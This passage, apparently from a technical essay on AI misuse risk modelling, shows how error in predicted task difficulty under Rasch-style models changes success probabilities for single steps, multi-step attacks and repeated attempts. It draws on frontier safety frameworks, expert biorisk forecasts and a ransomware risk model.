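According to Murray and colleagues, AI developers typically check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and then apply the safeguards for that threshold. This avoids estimating the difficulty of each attack step, but it does not give the probability of harm.

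*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's framework, which scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and observability. The paper gives the framework 0% for how precisely it defines its risk-modelling method, and notes that the source of the ratings is unclear. Multiplying the ratings also treats them as proportional to the quantities they represent. Doubling a hazard's likelihood rating doubles its score, even if its probability has risen tenfold.

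Murray and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the argument depends on a model being unable to complete a step, the step's predicted difficulty could serve as evidence, but error in the prediction would weaken the conclusion. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

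Experts can also estimate the whole risk at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This approach doesn't require ranking tasks, but the specialists still have to judge how much harder the real work is than the test. Nobody can check that judgement separately because it is part of a single estimate.

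## How much error does a predicted difficulty add to a risk estimate?

Suppose an analyst predicts that a step's difficulty is 4 logits above the ability of the attacker's model. The Rasch formula then gives a 0.018 chance of success. This is a plug-in estimate, because it treats the predicted difficulty as exact. Ge and colleagues calculate success probabilities this way. Their AUCs are unaffected, because allowing for the same amount of error on every task would leave the order of the scores unchanged. But a risk model multiplies the probability by the number of attacks and the damage each one does, so a probability that is four times too low makes the risk estimate four times too low.

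### One uncertain step

Suppose the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a residual spread, s, of 2 logits. If the step is 2 logits harder than predicted, the chance of success falls from 0.018 to 0.0025. If it is 2 logits easier, the chance rises to 0.12. The rise is more than six times the fall, so the average over all possible difficulties is higher than the plug-in estimate: 0.068, by numerical integration, compared with 0.018. About 70% of this average comes from the one-in-six chance that the step is at least 2 logits easier than predicted.

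For a step that will probably succeed, the plug-in estimate is too high. At a gap of +4, it is 0.982, while the average is 0.932. Averaging pulls every probability towards 0.5, which is also why the plug-in estimate is too low for a step that will probably fail.

A simple formula comes close to the average:

p ≈ σ((θ − b) / √(1 + πs²/8))

Here b is the predicted difficulty and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The formula replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve that has the same slope at zero. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over a normally distributed error gives the same curve, stretched sideways by a factor equal to the square root. With s = 2, the square root is 1.60, so a gap of −4 shrinks to −2.49 and p is 0.076.

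| Gap (θ − b) | Plug-in | Average, s = 1 | Average, s = 2 | Formula, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +4 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.932 | 0.924 |

The formula works well for middling probabilities of success but overestimates very small ones. At a gap of −6, it overstates the average probability by more than 60%, so numerical integration is safer for the hardest steps.

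The correction also depends heavily on the spread, s. A spread of 2.4 logits, the rough figure for held-out benchmarks, gives an average of 0.09 at a gap of −4. Including a level error with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits raises the average to 0.12, more than six times the plug-in estimate.

Neither the random forests of Zhou and colleagues nor METR's time-horizon curves need this correction, because both are fitted directly to observed successes and failures.

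Averaging also does not correct predictions that are systematically too low. If a predictor tends to underestimate the difficulty of very hard steps by 2 logits, the gap in the example should be centred on −6. The average with s = 2 is then 0.014, slightly below the original plug-in estimate of 0.018.

### Five steps that must all succeed

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a predicted gap of +1. Each step has a plug-in probability of 0.73, and multiplying the five gives 0.21 for the whole attack. If all five steps are one logit harder than predicted, each has a 0.50 chance of success and the attack has a 0.03 chance. If all five are one logit easier, those chances are 0.88 and 0.53.

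With s = 1 and independent errors, the analyst can average over the error at each step and multiply the results. Averaging lowers each step's chance of success from 0.73 to 0.70, and the attack's chance falls to 0.16. But if all five steps share a single error, the attack's average chance of success is 0.27. In that case, steps that are one logit easier than predicted raise the attack's chance of success by 0.32, while steps that are one logit harder lower it by only 0.18.

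The two cases differ because, when the error is shared, success on one step of the attack is evidence that the predictor has overestimated the difficulty of all five. The first step has a 0.70 chance of success. If it succeeds, the chance for the second rises to 0.74, and after four successes the chance for the fifth is 0.82. With independent errors, the chance stays at 0.70 for every step.

Murray and colleagues ask their experts for each step's chance of success given that the previous step succeeded, so the experts can raise the later probabilities to account for that success. A predictor that rates each step separately does not make this adjustment.

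Shared error is likely when one predictor rates every step. The predictor learned from one set of benchmarks, and its features may miss the same demand, such as avoiding detection, in all five steps. If a language model supplies the ratings, it may misjudge each step in a similar way. The attacker also uses the same model for every step, so an error in that model's estimated ability, θ, shifts all five gaps equally.

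How much of the error the steps share matters more as the errors get larger. Suppose each of the five steps has its own error of 2.4 logits and all five share a level error of 1.5 logits, which are the rough estimates from the agent studies. The attack's average chance of success is then about 0.16. An analyst who wrongly treated all the error as independent would get 0.09, and one who treated it all as shared would get 0.37.

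SaferAI's ransomware model shows how much an error shared by every step could change the risk estimate for a longer attack. Murray and colleagues estimate that attackers without AI have a 6.4% probability of technical success, which is the product of the probabilities of nine uncertain steps, ranging from 50% to 90%. Making every step one logit harder would reduce the product to 0.3%, and making every step one logit easier would raise it to 32%. Their simple calculation gives yearly damage of $102 million, based on 10 attackers, 200 attempts each and $0.8 million in damage per success. With the shared error, that figure would be about $5 million if the steps were harder or $505 million if they were easier.

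### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. The table gives the chance of at least one success when the predicted gap is −4 and s is 2. In the third column, the attacker faces the same step on every attempt, so the prediction error is the same each time. In the fourth, the attacker faces a new target on every attempt, and each target has its own error.

| Attempts | Plug-in | Same error each time | New error each time |
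|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.999 |

With 100 attempts at the same step, the plug-in estimate is too high. It implies that an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed, but the step might be several logits harder than predicted, in which case the attacker will probably keep failing. Real attacks are likely to fall between the last two columns, because different targets share only some sources of error. Attempts may also affect one another, as when a failed attack alerts the defenders.

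An analyst who only wants the expected yearly damage doesn't need to know which column applies, because 100 attempts produce 6.8 successes on average in both, compared with 1.8 under the plug-in assumption. Which column applies matters when one success would be a catastrophe, since the important number is then the chance of at least one success.

### Comparison with the other uncertainties

The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are also uncertain. Murray and colleagues give ranges for these quantities in the ransomware attack, based on simulated experts' estimates for attackers using the best AI available in October 2025.

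| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.0044 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total yearly damage | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The chance of success has the widest range. If the first four factors were independent and their ranges symmetrical on a log scale, their combined range would span a factor of about 200, close to the published 199. Under the same assumptions, the chance of success would account for about 45% of the variance in the logarithm of yearly damage. However, Murray and colleagues used a different measure of sensitivity across all nine attacks and concluded that the four main factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty.

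These ranges come from experts' estimates, and a difficulty predictor might be much less certain about individual steps. For attackers without AI, Murray and colleagues put the probability of running malicious code on the target's systems at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 logits. Their other steps have standard deviations between 0.4 and 1.0 logits, excluding steps whose range includes 100%. If a predictor had a residual spread of 2.4 logits, a step it put at 50% would have a range from 2% to 98%. The comparison may be unfair to predictors, since the 2.4 logits come from measured errors while the experts' ranges could be too narrow.

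The range of possible probabilities is even wider, in relative terms, for an unlikely step. At a gap of −4 with s = 2, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.0007 and 0.33, a factor of almost 500, so that step alone would add more uncertainty than the whole ransomware model contains.

Uncertainty about ability is usually smaller than uncertainty about difficulty. The average error of 0.79 logits in Ge and colleagues' ability predictions corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1. With a residual spread of 2.4, this raises the total error for one step to only 2.6. Ability error matters more in a long attack, because the same error affects every step.

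An analyst can also use harmless tests to reduce the error in the estimate of a system's ability. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that uncertainty about ability falls roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would roughly halve it. More tests on other tasks would not eliminate the error in the predicted difficulty of an untried step.

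### Carrying the whole distribution

The most direct remedy is to use a distribution of difficulties in the risk model instead of a single value. The analyst can then draw from it at random. Murray and colleagues do this with their experts' ranges, using 100,000 draws for the ransomware attack. They warn against multiplying the experts' most likely values, because the product is not a meaningful statistic of the total risk. The results can be very lopsided. With the human experts' estimates, the average yearly damage was higher than the damage in at least three-quarters of the draws.

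To include shared error, the analyst can use one value of the level error, L, for all the steps in each draw and a separate value of e, the step's own error, for each step. She also uses one value of θ for the whole attack. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) uses a similar structure for reading tests, where each question's difficulty is the passage's average plus the question's own deviation. That model takes the average from the predicted complexity of the text, but an analyst would need to treat the average as uncertain too.

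Murray and colleagues already include one kind of shared error. In each draw, they take every factor from the same expert, so an expert who is optimistic about attackers affects the whole calculation. This captures disagreement between experts but not a mistake they all make.

In large exams, carrying the uncertainty in question parameters through to the scores takes a lot of computation. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020), which concerns a test of people's capacity for work, explains that scorers commonly treat the parameters as exact for this reason. A risk model with a dozen steps is small enough to avoid this problem. The main difficulty is getting enough data to estimate the spreads of L and e, and a reliable estimate of L's spread would require predictions for many held-out benchmarks.

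The expected response curves of Mislevy and colleagues, which account for uncertainty in predicted difficulty, worked well on a human exam. Treating difficulties as exact does less harm when people have already answered the new questions. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) describes adding three new tasks to a test after 100 people had answered them. Treating estimates from an earlier group as exact gave almost the same average results for the new tasks as accounting for the uncertainty in those estimates. An untried step has no answers to correct its predicted difficulty, and the agent studies have not tested whether averaging over difficulty error improves their probabilities.

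### Reporting a cautious case

The analyst can also report the chance of success if the step is easier than expected, for example by using a difficulty that has only a 10% chance of being too high. With a gap of −4 and s = 2, that difficulty gives a 0.19 chance of success, compared with an average of 0.068.

A cautious difficulty estimate is easy to calculate, but using one separately for every step can mislead. In the five-step attack with s = 1, doing so gives a 0.61 chance of success. The chance that all five steps are at least that easy is 10% if the errors are fully shared, but only one in 100,000 if they are independent. It is better to simulate the whole attack and report a high percentile of its success probability.

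A cautious case is useful for deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough, but less useful for deciding which attack to address first. The least understood attack may look the most dangerous simply because its range is widest. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount over an expected value, and a simulation can supply both.

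Researchers could test cautious estimates on tasks that models have already attempted. If the method works, about 10% of held-out tasks should be easier than their cautious difficulty. Researchers should check each new benchmark separately, because a level error could make the figure 2% on one and 40% on another.

### Combining predictors

An analyst might hope to reduce the error by averaging predictions from rubrics, human times and text. If two predictors each have a residual spread of s and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of the two has a spread of:

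s × √((1 + r) / 2)

With s = 2.4, the spread falls to 1.7 if the errors are independent, but only to 2.3 if their correlation, r, is 0.8. A correlation that high is plausible when the same language model supplies both the ratings and the estimated times. To measure r, researchers would need both predictors' errors on the same held-out tasks, preferably from several new benchmarks.

The tests so far are not encouraging. Ge and colleagues' predictions for held-out benchmarks got worse when they added embeddings to the ratings. In *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM*, Sharpnack and Lo (2026) trained a model on 468 questions from a vocabulary exercise in a practice version of the Duolingo English Test and tested it on 117 others. Adding BERT embeddings to 15 simple features, such as word frequency, also made the predictions worse, because the model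 learned quirks of the training questions.

More training tasks may help more than extra predictors. *AutoIRT* (2024) reports that, in a simulation with 100, 400 or 1,600 training questions, predictions for new questions improved dramatically as the number rose. However, the simulation generated each question's difficulty from two features that the predictor had as inputs. Real tasks may be hard partly for reasons the features don't capture, and training on more tasks would not remove the resulting error.

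Combining predictions can also count the same information more than once. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) combines separate analyses of an exam from different periods. Each analysis starts from a prior about how hard questions usually are, so multiplying the results would count the prior several times. To avoid this, the paper removes the prior from each analysis and puts a single one back.

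For example, suppose tasks have an average difficulty of 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Two independent pieces of evidence each suggest that a particular task has a difficulty of 4, with a standard error of 2.5. Combining each piece with the prior gives an estimate of 2. If the analyst then multiplies the two resulting distributions, the prior is counted twice, and the estimate is still 2, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Counting the prior only once gives 2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Double-counting therefore makes the task look easier than it should and the standard deviation too small.

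### Updating the prediction with safe trials

If it is safe to try the step a few times, for instance on an isolated copy of a system, the analyst can use the predicted difficulty as a prior and update it with the results. With a gap of −4 and s = 2, her initial estimate of the success probability is 0.068. Five failures would lower it to 0.029, and one success in five would raise it to 0.12. The observed success rates alone, 0 and 0.20, would be poor estimates after so few trials.

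Exam designers have tested this approach more than any of the others, and the number of answers they need varies widely. According to Sharpnack and Lo, a high-stakes test often needs hundreds of answers per question when designers rely on answers alone. *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (2024) describes an earlier method that also used each question's content and needed only a few answers per question. Ge and colleagues tested updates to estimates of AI agents' ability. Their prior was most useful in the first few trials, and the results outweighed it after about 40 tasks.

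Fewer trials can also be enough if each one provides more information. In simulations, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found that question difficulty was estimated more accurately from a model's probability of answering correctly than from only whether it was right. A pass-or-fail record does not distinguish a failure that had a 40% chance of success from one that had a 0.1% chance. However, a long task with many actions usually has no single probability to record, so the analyst would have to estimate the chance of success from repeated runs.

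When nobody can attempt the hazardous step, trials of similar but harmless tasks can reveal part of the error in its predicted difficulty. Suppose the level error, which all these tasks share, has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and each task's own error has a standard deviation of 2.4. If the analyst accurately measured the difficulty of nine harmless tasks, her uncertainty about the level error would fall to 0.7 logits. The total error for the hazardous step would fall only from 2.8 to 2.5, because its own error would remain. The gain would be larger for a long attack, where the level error affects every step. But the harmless tasks have to share the cause of the error. If the hazardous step is harder than predicted because of active defenders, trials on an undefended system will not show it.
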